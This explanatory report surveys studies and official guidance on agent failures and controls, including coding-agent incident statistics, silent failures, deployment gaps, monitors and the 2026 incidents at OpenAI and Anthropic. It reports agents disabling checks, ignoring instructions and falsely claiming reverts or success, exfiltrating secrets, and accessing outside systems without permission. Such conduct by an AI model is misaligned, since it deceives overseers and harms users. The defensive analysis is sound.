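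Al Hasan and Biswas combined these reports with 185 research papers to define 33 types of risk. An incident can belong to several types. The table lists the seven most common types, plus loops for comparison.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassing access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
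| Losing track of earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming work without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting unverified work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Repeating failed tool calls endlessly | 2 | 0.4% |

The fifth type, labelled "deception", consists of unsupported claims and doesn't imply intent. Loops may be common despite their low count, because some infinite loops went into a separate category for exhausted resources, and a user who sees an agent repeating itself can often stop it.

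The reviewers rated 326 of the incidents, or 60%, as high or critical severity. People are more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy comment, so this percentage doesn't apply to agent failures in general. Similarly, bug fixing and configuration account for over 65% of the incidents, but the study has no figures for how often people use agents for these tasks without trouble.

Most of the reports date from the second half of 2025, and some of the problems may have eased since. Cases of lost context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas think models that accept longer texts could explain the decline, but the reports don't consistently include the user's model.

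One study found that many severe incidents produced neither a syntax error nor a failing test. In one case, a user asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes. Everything ran, so an ordinary test of the software would have passed. The user discovered the mistake six months later, after being billed $2,400 for services that should have cost about $30.

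In another case, an agent that had to fix mismatched data types commented out the code that checked the data, so the error message disappeared. A test suite isn't a reliable measure of an agent's work if the agent is allowed to change the code or the tests until the errors stop.

Al Hasan and Biswas don't say how many of the severe incidents were of this kind, or how many of the affected projects had tests at all. Their way of collecting cases also favours failures that tests miss, because when a test catches an agent's mistake, the developer will usually fix it without writing a report. The study therefore shows that passing tests don't prove a run was safe, but it can't show what proportion of agents' mistakes a good set of tests would catch.

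### Checking the environment

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that coding agents need stronger controls while they run. They recommend that agents read the current state of a project before making major changes, and that risky tasks come with narrower permissions, restore points and human approval for sensitive steps. They also want tools to accept a claim of success only with evidence, such as a list of changed files or command output, and to stop safely if the evidence doesn't support the claim.

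Advocates of extended practice can reply that several of these controls are tests of the environment. One user told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent falsely claimed to have reverted the change. A short script could compare the project before and after the job and fail if any existing line had changed or disappeared. It would have caught both the change and the false claim. For the expensive database, a script could add up the monthly price of everything the agent planned to create and compare the total with a limit.

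Al Hasan and Biswas partly agree. They say validation should check whether an agent respected its constraints and left its surroundings in a consistent state. Some benchmarks already work similarly. τ-bench and OSWorld, which Huo and colleagues mention, assess the state of the system after the agent has finished.

The two positions differ mainly over when the check runs. A test before release covers a sample of jobs, but the same script can run after every real job and catch a violation that never occurred in the sample. Programmers have long left such checks in working software. They are particularly useful for agents because, by the 3/*n* rule, even a large sample cannot rule out many failures. They can also detect faults that appear only in operation, if somebody has written a check for them.

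A check after the job is early enough if the agent has only edited files under version control, because the harness can discard the changes. It is too late for actions that nobody can undo. In another of the incidents, an agent investigating an authorization error searched the developer's machine for credentials, took secrets from a file named `.env.server` and sent them in a web request. A check afterwards could have shown the developer that the secrets needed replacing, but only a control before the request could have prevented the leak. This could have been a dedicated layer that inspects outgoing data, or a separate account for the agent without permission to read the file.

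## Silent failures: eight weeks of incidents in one production system

Tests and monitors can keep passing while an agent does the wrong thing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 such incidents from eight weeks of running a personal assistant. Wu, an independent researcher, built and operates the assistant. Its 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of settings and behaviour kept passing during most of the incidents.

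### How Wu recorded the incidents

The assistant has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. It uses OpenClaw, exchanges messages with its user through WhatsApp and Discord, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Some of these collect material, have a language model summarise it and send the user the result.

Wu counted a fault as an incident if it reached the live system, lasted for some time while every automated indicator looked normal, and was later described in a full written report. All 22 incidents date from 9 April to 2 June. Each report traces the chain of causes and sorts them into a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it.

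| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A protective script failed because macOS lacks a command that Linux has |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, none of them the right one on the live system |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of detail | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
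| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Missed steps and blocked diagnostics | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file that OpenClaw reserves for its own use. If the file contains any text, OpenClaw prompts the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, then strips that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user therefore got no answer to any message, although every component worked as designed. The assistant's tool proxy now stops the agent from writing to that file.

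### Gray failure in cloud systems

Cloud engineers have long known about failures that their monitors miss. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, define a gray failure as one in which a system appears unhealthy to at least one application but healthy to the system's own observer. Based on their experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud, they attribute most cloud incidents to such failures. Li and Huang presented case studies from Azure in a conference talk, *Gray Failure* (2024).

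In one example, a faulty driver cut off a virtual machine's network connection. The monitoring program kept receiving the machine's heartbeat, a regular signal showing that it is running, because the signal went through the host computer instead of the broken connection. Nothing repaired the machine until a customer complained.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring how well the system works for the applications that use it, for example by sending test traffic between servers, instead of only checking whether each machine is running. They also envision an "independent plane" outside the core system that combines observations from many components, because observations from any one component show only part of the problem. They were arguing for a separate monitoring layer years before anyone sold one for LLM agents, but their argument doesn't require that layer to approve every action.

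### An error that became news

Wu argues that language models make hidden failures worse. In a gray failure, the detector receives no warning, whereas in what Wu calls a "fail-plausible" failure, the model turns an error into a convincing but false account.

The clearest example began with a malformed character in text collected from the web. A nightly job sends about 290 notes to a model, stores what the model extracts, and then asks a model to find themes across the results. The character made the program fail partway through writing a request, but the program sent the truncated request anyway and received the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

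The program then printed the error on standard output, which also carried results to the next step. That step saved the error messages as if they were findings. When the model looked for themes in them, it wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important repair was `>&2`, a short instruction that sends log messages to the separate channel for errors. Although the failure looked new, Unix programmers have kept results and errors apart in this way for decades. The repair did not require finding out why the model had picked Hugging Face.

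Wu considers this class specific to systems with language models, but one of the four examples shows that it is not clearly limited to them. When the model call for a weekly review failed, an ordinary script sent some leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it. Models do fabricate in other systems, though. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with tool faults ended in a confident fabrication, which began when the agent first encountered the bad data and accepted it.

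### Sixty days without a backup

In the longest incident, a scheduled job that copied data to an external drive failed with a permission error for 60 days. The failure was unrelated to a model's output. Wu investigated and ruled out six explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership and a physical disconnection.

The diagnostic tools made the search harder because some returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. The Mac's own log eventually showed that macOS denies scheduled jobs full disk access by default, and that the same restriction had blocked the diagnostic tools. An empty list of locked files had meant only that the tool lacked permission to check. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

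### What found the failures

Wu roughly estimates that people reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. They noticed, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user, with no coding allowed.

Wu also examined whether the governance checks in place at the time could have prevented the first 15 incidents. Those checks could not have fully prevented any of them, and would have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15.

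The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it sounds, because the study included an incident only if the automated indicators had missed it. Any failure that the checks prevented is therefore absent. The 13 is a judgement by the people who wrote the new checks. To support it, they tested new checks by deliberately introducing the fault each one should detect, much as mutation testing does for ordinary tests. This exposed 67 older checks that had run empty code for months and passed every time.

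### Simple parts and the joins between them

Wu concludes that none of the failing parts was complex. The faults that stayed hidden longest were in what Wu calls "seams", such as the gap between the list of jobs and the actual schedule, or between a monitor and what it monitors. Tests usually cover the individual parts, and cover combinations only if somebody thought of them. Twenty parts have 190 possible pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more, although most of these pairs never interact.

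Every new protection adds another component that can fail. After discovering the job that nobody had scheduled, Wu built a program that compares the declared jobs with the real schedule and corrects any difference. The declaration and the schedule recorded one job differently, so the program created a duplicate entry, which came back three times. Wu eventually barred audits from changing anything. Another fix, a shared helper for retrying failed calls, silently stopped twenty scripts partway through.

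These experiences led to a standing rule, the "Sunset Law", that puts removing complexity ahead of adding protection. Before adding a mechanism, the developer must try to remove an equivalent one. Each job, setting or other item should also be represented only once in the system, because two copies will eventually differ.

Huang and colleagues describe a related effect in data centres, which have several core switches so that traffic can avoid one that stops. If a switch silently drops some of its traffic instead, the network keeps using it. Suppose a request goes out to *m* servers and each message takes one of *n* switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is:

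1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*

With 16 switches and 100 servers, this is 99.8%, so one bad switch slows nearly every request. If each switch has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad rises from 3.9% with four switches to 14.9% with sixteen. Extra switches protect against a complete stop but make trouble from a partial failure more likely.

### What one system can establish

The study is weaker evidence about seams than about the individual incidents. Thousands of tests had already removed many faults within components, so faults between components would make up most of the remainder even if they were originally less common. "Seam" is also a broad term, since almost any fault can be described as lying between two things. And a fault may stay hidden mainly because nobody checks the output. People rarely open a backup until they need it, whereas the user reads a digest every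 day.

Wu reports that incidents declined in the five weeks after the Sunset Law took effect, while development continued at the same pace, but cautions that other causes may explain the decline. Five weeks is also too short to confirm it, because one earlier failure stayed hidden for 60 days, and a similar one could have begun during those weeks without yet appearing in the count.

Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also helped build the system and drafted the paper. The incident reports are public, so others can check the details. But they describe one Mac and an unusually attentive operator, and Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere.

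The assistant is not a clear example for either camp, because it already has a control plane, including a proxy that filters tool calls. The Sunset Law is a good reason not to add a layer that duplicates existing controls. But it could also support adding a shared layer to replace forty copies of a spending rule, provided the team deletes the copies.

### Agents that forget when the platform restarts them

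*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) provides broader evidence about one kind of join, between an agent framework and the platform it runs on. Companies often run agents in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes treat containers as disposable, and replacing one discards any files stored only inside it. The LangGraph framework, however, lets agents continue old conversations, pause for a person's approval and resume interrupted work. If a conversation is stored only inside a container, it can be lost when the container is replaced, even though the framework and the platform both behave as documented.

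Mastouri and colleagues used a language model to find such conflicts in the documentation of LangGraph, Docker, Docker Compose and Kubernetes, then reviewed the results by hand. They derived 14 "operational contracts", which are guarantees that a deployment must provide when the platform does something like restart a container. They checked the contracts against the code and settings of 433 open-source LangGraph systems and found that at least one contract applied to 327 of them.

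| What the deployment should provide | Systems assessed | Systems that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives replacement of the container | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| A run waiting for a person survives a restart | 56 | 23 (41.1%) |
| The system has a way to resume interrupted background work | 61 | 54 (88.5%) |
| A killed agent's sandboxes and paid resources get released | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
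| Running work has enough time to finish at shutdown | 8 | 8 (100%) |

All eight failures in the last row happen because LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker kills the container after 10 seconds unless someone changes the setting. The failure in the third row directly affects safety controls, because a team may have added the pause so that a person could approve a risky action, and a routine restart then discards the request.

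The researchers next ran 12 of the systems and restarted, replaced or killed their containers. Of 16 failures they had predicted from the code, 14 occurred. The other two were predicted for a system whose prebuilt image contained protections that did not appear in the repository. Deployments that the researchers expected to withstand these disruptions did so in all seven conclusive tests.

The 433 systems are public GitHub projects with at least ten stars and files for running them in a container. Some may be demonstrations that nobody relies on, so companies' own agents could do better or worse. The 12 test systems cover as many contracts as possible, so they can't show how common the failures are.

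Mastouri and colleagues searched 39,261 code changes and issue reports to find out how developers repair these faults, and identified 122 repairs. Only 80 fully provided the missing guarantee, and 95 changed application code without changing the deployment files. Thirteen repairs were meant to let running work finish before a shutdown, but only two also made the platform wait long enough. In the other 11, Docker may cut off the orderly shutdown after ten seconds. Eight of the repairs for interrupted runs report the interruption but do not resume the work.

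Resuming can also cause harm because LangGraph may repeat the step that was in progress, so an agent could charge a customer twice. Five repairs give each external action a unique key, the same remedy as for the duplicate workshop booking. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether the action has already taken effect before retrying it.

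This study supports Wu's view that working parts can fail in combination, with evidence from far more systems. It also favours extending existing engineering practice, since web developers have kept important data outside containers for years. Repairs were often incomplete, which is a reason to build the protections into the framework or platform as defaults instead of leaving them to each team.

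### Do agents break reliability engineering?

Liu (2026) argues in *ADE-PRF* that such methods are not enough for agents. In Liu's view, reliability engineering assumes that a system's behaviour changes through chains of causes that people can interpret. But a language model can give very different outputs for the same input depending on its context, and ordinary monitoring treats a gradual decline as normal variation. If an agent returned a thousand correctly formatted responses whose content started to deteriorate at the five-hundredth, a monitor that checks only for errors and delays would not detect the decline.

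Liu, of the Shanghai company Qijing Digital Technology, proposes a "Trust Margin", a score from 0 to 100 that combines 20 signals such as processor load, tool use and the share of tasks that pass validation. A forecasting program predicts the score eight hours ahead. Liu tried this for 15 days on six agent profiles.

The best forecasting method had an average error of 1.228 points, barely better than the 1.229 from assuming the score would stay the same. Liu puts more weight on the method's 76.8% accuracy in predicting the direction of change. But Liu also reports that the score fell over eight hours in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would apparently have done as well. Liu acknowledges that predicting the score is not the same as predicting failure.

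The argument about causes is still partly right, because nobody can list the steps inside a model that led from "Bad JSON" to a story about Hugging Face. But engineers could trace everything before and after the model's response, and that was enough to find and repair the fault. Liu's monitor contains no language model, because a monitor should give reproducible results that people can audit. The validation pass rate, a fairly direct check of the agents' work, best separated healthy agents from degraded ones.

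### Comparing the report with the actual state

An operator can often detect a false report without knowing how the agent produced it. If an agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, a script can check whether the payment service has a record of that refund for the order. Accountants do something similar when they reconcile a company's books with its bank statements.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents made such false claims in 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. After each conversation, the benchmark compared the final state of the environment with the correct one. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of those. They did so in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. Telecom was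 the only setting with such a customer, so something else about its tasks may explain part of the difference.

Model judges that read the conversation were poor at detecting false success. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier of word patterns scored 0.83, so it is useful for choosing conversations to inspect, but a database query would show directly whether the task had succeeded.

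Agents can also be required to check their work before they claim success. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed 3D objects in computer-aided design software. Agents that made a single attempt falsely announced success 22 times out of 156. When agents had to measure the object before announcing that it was finished, the number of false announcements fell to 5. Another group received the same feedback without the requirement and made 14 false announcements, so the requirement probably accounts for much of the improvement.

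Sometimes the source of the data is wrong, as when a service ignores part of a request and returns a plausible number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports faults like this in 11 of 15 public research services. Its program, SilentGuard, makes the harness send extra queries whose results must be consistent with each other. Suppose a catalogue has 120 blood samples, of which 30 are frozen. The counts of frozen and unfrozen samples must add up to 120. If the service ignores the "frozen" filter, it returns 120 for both, and the counts add up to 240 instead.

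Dip and colleagues tested several ways of using this check on seven openly available models:

| What the harness does when the check fails | Wrong answers with a faulty service |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% |
| Warns the model | 70.1% |
| Warns the model and lets it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% |

The models often mentioned the warning and gave the wrong number anyway, so the harness had to enforce the result. SilentGuard is a small dedicated component, but its check is a form of metamorphic testing applied to live requests. It mostly prevents errors by refusing to answer. It can't detect a fault that leaves the sums consistent. For example, a database that has lost half its records might report 15 frozen and 45 unfrozen samples out of 60, and the check would pass.

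Comparing reports with accounts and databases would not have caught the false news about Hugging Face, because the digest made no claim about those accounts or databases. But the nightly job could have counted how many of the 290 notes produced a valid response and withheld the digest if too many had failed. Liu's objection is strongest when an agent's writing gradually gets worse, because there is no failed request to count and no record to compare the writing with. Finding this decline still depends largely on people who regularly read the output.

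## What the Five Eyes cyber agencies told organisations in May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance published advice on controlling agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies have no products to sell, whereas much of the other advice comes from companies that sell agents or the software to control them.

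The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses. It offers advice but no new evidence. The agencies illustrate each risk with an invented scenario and don't measure how well any control works. They probably also err towards caution, because security agencies don't get blamed when a company decides not to use an agent.

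### Five classes of risk

| Class | The agencies' scenario | A similar problem without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's broad access | A stolen service account |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" | A program that ignores a revoked permission until it restarts |
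| Behaviour | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them | A helper program with more rights than its user |
| Structural | Agents keep replanning and handing on unclear subtasks until resources run short | Servers that overload each other with retries |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs don't show which one caused it | A fault somewhere in a chain of networked services |

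The insider did not have permission to delete the logs, but the agent did. Security engineers have called this a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. Limiting the agent to the permissions it shares with the user, as the O'Reilly essay proposed, would prevent this problem.

The behaviour class also includes a less familiar example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. An ordinary script would not invent this shortcut, but a human administrator with a bonus for uptime might. This is one reason companies don't let administrators disable updates without approval.

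### When agents keep replanning

The structural scenario begins with a small flaw in the code that coordinates planning, retrieval and execution agents. The agents replan repeatedly and pass each other ambiguous subtasks, and the extra tool calls and messages strain the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then invent results, which others accept. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which returns harmful instructions. These compromise a second agent, and the false information spreads until sensitive data is exposed.

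A step limit on each agent would not necessarily stop the first stage. Suppose every agent may make ten tool calls and delegates three subtasks, each to a new agent. After six rounds of delegation there are 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 729 = 1,093 agents, which can make 10,930 calls without any of them exceeding its limit. A rate limit, which the agencies recommend, only slows this down, since 100 calls a minute still allows 144,000 a day. The agencies also want delegated authority to expire after a set time, which helps, but they never spell out the simplest effective bound, a single budget shared by all the agents.

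The later stages have ordinary remedies too. A list of approved tools would keep the agent from using unknown ones, and checking tool responses could catch some of the harmful instructions. Each remedy breaks the chain at a different point, so the system does not depend on any one of them working perfectly.

The agencies argue that analysing components separately is insufficient because the danger often comes from how they interact. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An analyst lists the actions by which one part of a system controls another, then asks when each action would be dangerous to take, to omit, to take at the wrong time or to continue too long. Asking when it would be dangerous to continue the action "hand a subtask to another agent" too long leads the analyst to the replanning loop. Safety engineers used this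 method before LLM agents existed, so an established technique can apply even to a problem that no single component contains.

### One discipline, some new components

Advocates of extended practice can quote the agencies' statement that organisations should handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". The agencies reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT.

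Advocates of a dedicated layer can quote the recommendations later in the same document:

| Recommendation | Existing counterpart | What agents add |
|---|---|---|
| A central policy decision point that rules on every action | Zero trust, in which systems check each request wherever it comes from | Some rules need to know the agent's task |
| "Safety contracts" that agents cannot override | Database permissions and locked settings | Little, if the rules are fixed |
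| Automatic cuts in permissions after unexpected behaviour | Locking an account after failed logins | Somebody must define "unexpected" for a program that varies its steps |
| A second agent that checks new tasks against policy | Review by a colleague | A new component that can itself be wrong |

The two passages are consistent, because handling a risk within an existing framework can still involve buying something new. When spam became a problem, for example, companies installed filters built for email, and the staff who already looked after their servers ran the filters. The agencies similarly leave responsibility for agents with existing security functions and give those functions some additional tools. A company could follow this advice by adding agents to the policy engine it already has, or by buying one of the commercial control planes.

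The distinction is not absolute, because the agencies also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. A yearly review of access rights, for example, would miss an agent that exists for two minutes. The agencies therefore recommend checking authority at each request and giving agents credentials that expire when the job ends. The same department can be responsible for both methods, but it has to change how it works.

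The recommendation to use a second agent is the hardest to defend. Madatha argues that a component with unpredictable behaviour cannot be a trustworthy control on another such component. This is right if "trustworthy" means guaranteed, but an imperfect check can still prevent a lot of harm, as Anthropic's classifier did. The agencies also suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person when the stakes are high. They insist that designers or operators decide when a person must approve, so that an agent cannot exempt itself from review.

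However, the agencies do not say that the approving agents should run on different models. A company could follow the recommendation with copies of one model, but He and Yu's experiment suggests it might get almost nothing for the extra cost.

### Only for low-risk tasks

The agencies admit that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature. They also say current evaluation methods are so limited that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible". Until these improve, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to value reversibility over efficiency.

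The advice to avoid using agents for high-stakes actions is sensible, but it does not address the dispute, which is about agents that pay invoices or change production systems. If an agent only sorts meeting notes, a restricted account and a backup are probably enough, and few companies would pay for more. The agencies know that higher-stakes agents exist, because they open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Their recommendations for high-stakes actions would be unnecessary if everyone followed the advice to avoid such actions.

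A low-risk task can also become a high-risk one. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job in staging, and the law professor's agent was only updating page numbers. Both were dangerous because of what they could access. A company that sorts its agents by task would have classed both as safe, so it should sort them by access instead, including any credentials they can reach. The agencies partly cover this by advising against broad access and asking for mechanisms that stop a low-risk agent from moving on to riskier work.

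An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it deploys any agent, including least privilege, sandboxes, rate limits, tested incident response plans, and credentials that expire when a job ends. An expired token would have been useless to the agent at PocketOS. All of these are established practice, so the agencies are telling organisations to fix ordinary controls first and add new components afterwards. Beyond that, they neither rank their recommendations nor estimate what each would cost, so a small firm gets little help in choosing from a long list.

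### What NIST has produced since February

The agencies refer readers to several publications by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has begun its own work on agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, covers voluntary guidelines for industry standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST drew on a public consultation from January to shape the initiative. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* separates the risks agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, from those that arise when a model's output controls software. It also asks where existing security methods fall short for agents.

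On identity, NIST's answer so far is mostly to apply existing standards. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes shared passwords, long-lived keys, overly broad access and agents that run under their user's account, and calls many of these the same problems that have troubled identity systems for decades. The post recommends standards that would have helped at PocketOS, if its hosting company had supported them:

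- Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key. The caller must sign each request with that key, so an agent that finds only the token in a file cannot use it.
- Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a precisely limited permission, such as changing domains without being able to delete volumes.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the principles NIST published in October, after a concept paper drew more than 600 responses. They include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access temporary, and recording its actions in a log it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

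NIST's work on security controls started in 2025, before the initiative. Its catalogue, SP 800-53, contains hundreds of controls, and an "overlay" adapts a selection of them to a particular use. NIST (2026) published an outline of the first AI overlay in January, with 11 sample controls. All 11 add explanation, and one also changes a value that the organisation has to set, but none changes what a control requires. The entry on least privilege, for instance, keeps the rule and adds an explanation that it applies to models and data pipelines as well as people.

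That overlay is for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine breakdowns, so it is only indirect evidence of what NIST will do for agents. NIST has also invited proposals for controls not in the catalogue. The volume on agents is the last in a series that NIST plans to finish in 2027, if it has the resources. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October, still lists the overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems as proposals. (The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) So a company cannot yet look up how NIST would adapt its controls to agents.

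NIST's work on incidents goes furthest beyond its older categories. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. The system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyber incident. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions don't count, because the agencies treat them as instructed.

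The category is new, but the practices build on NIST's existing guide to incident response. That guide may need more than a new definition, because response plans often start with finding an intruder and locking them out, which does not help when the harmful program is the company's own and has valid credentials. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update the guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

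### Agents that belong to different organisations

Most of this advice assumes that one organisation can decide what every agent in a system may do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when no single organisation can. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and funded the report, and the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it. The report carries the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute, but the government does not vouch for its accuracy or commit to any action. It also comes from a different part of the Australian government than the Five Eyes guidance.

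Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by how much common governance the agents share:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's internal claims system |
| Federated | Several organisations agree on shared rules | A marketplace where different firms' agents trade |
| Open | No central authority | Agents that meet strangers' agents on the internet |

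They argue that fewer controls remain within a single organisation's reach at each tier. How much this matters depends on the failure. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a wholesaler's sales agent. If the agents get stuck in a loop, either firm can end it by limiting how many replies its own agent sends. But if the purchasing agent orders 500 chairs, receives no answer and orders again, a unique order number prevents a duplicate only if the wholesaler's system recognises it. The firms therefore need a common format. The wholesaler also needs a way to confirm that the retailer authorised its agent to spend that much.

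Other failures might be invisible to both firms. If two competing wholesalers let agents set prices in response to each other, prices could keep rising while each firm's records look normal. Only someone with data from both, such as a marketplace operator or regulator, could easily detect the pattern.

A dedicated layer does not solve this, because the retailer's control plane cannot inspect or stop the wholesaler's agent. Extended engineering practice has the same limit when it depends on how a firm configures its own agents. Endpoint controls work better here, since the wholesaler's order system can refuse a suspicious order regardless of who sent it. In a federated setting, firms can also agree on rules in advance, as banks and shops do when they join a card payment network.

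The official advice is least developed for the open tier. The Five Eyes agencies recommend refusing any agent that is missing from a trusted registry, which works inside a company but not for a shop that serves the public. NIST says a business may not be able to tell an agent from a human customer if the customer has given the agent a password. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of NIST's identity project by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the project does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may.

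The October practices leave a similar gap, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The practices mainly address the firms that train and test agents, and leave the organisations those agents reach to protect themselves. He advises these organisations to keep logs in the receiving system, where the agent cannot change them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice requires no special product. A wholesaler that receives an order from an unknown agent can keep its own record of the order and ask for payment before shipping, as it would with an unknown human customer.

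## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their agents' unauthorised actions in 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. The most serious cases happened in tests of hacking ability, for which the companies had reduced the models' safeguards.

Both companies have since described what they changed. Outsiders can check only part of these accounts, but several of the changes took time and money, which makes them easier to believe. The table sorts the main changes described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and, for OpenAI's outside evaluators, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

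| Kind | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established practice | Isolation | Frontier training without live internet | Computing clusters that block outbound traffic by default |
| Established practice | Narrower access | Sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges | Fewer accounts with standing access to models or customer data |
| Established practice | Pausing | Paused training and held back a release | Paused some tests and some training |
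| Dedicated assurance | Monitoring agents as they work | Covers all internal use with tools | Blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Dedicated assurance | Documents about risk | Safety cases | Risk reports |
| Dedicated assurance | Outside evaluators | Four organisations with access to internal systems | A planned review by METR, which evaluates AI models |

### Closing the network

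Anthropic attributed its first incidents to a problem familiar to system administrators. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that configuration was wrong. Its new rules for outside testers therefore start with a sandbox that has no internet access, a check of that setting before every test, and access keys stored outside the sandbox.

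In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases with "minimal real-world impact". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations. The restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

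OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access too, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole cluster. It can also stop them faster. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) describes a "Control Room" that can halt further model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command. The switch is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a job has no stop mechanism. But a script that an agent started earlier, like the two that Ash left running, doesn't need the model and could continue.

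Anthropic began strengthening its security in April, months before it disclosed the incidents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where it had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company with plenty of money and expertise therefore had many of the right controls but did not extend them to evaluations, which supports the complaint that "properly applied" is a demanding condition.

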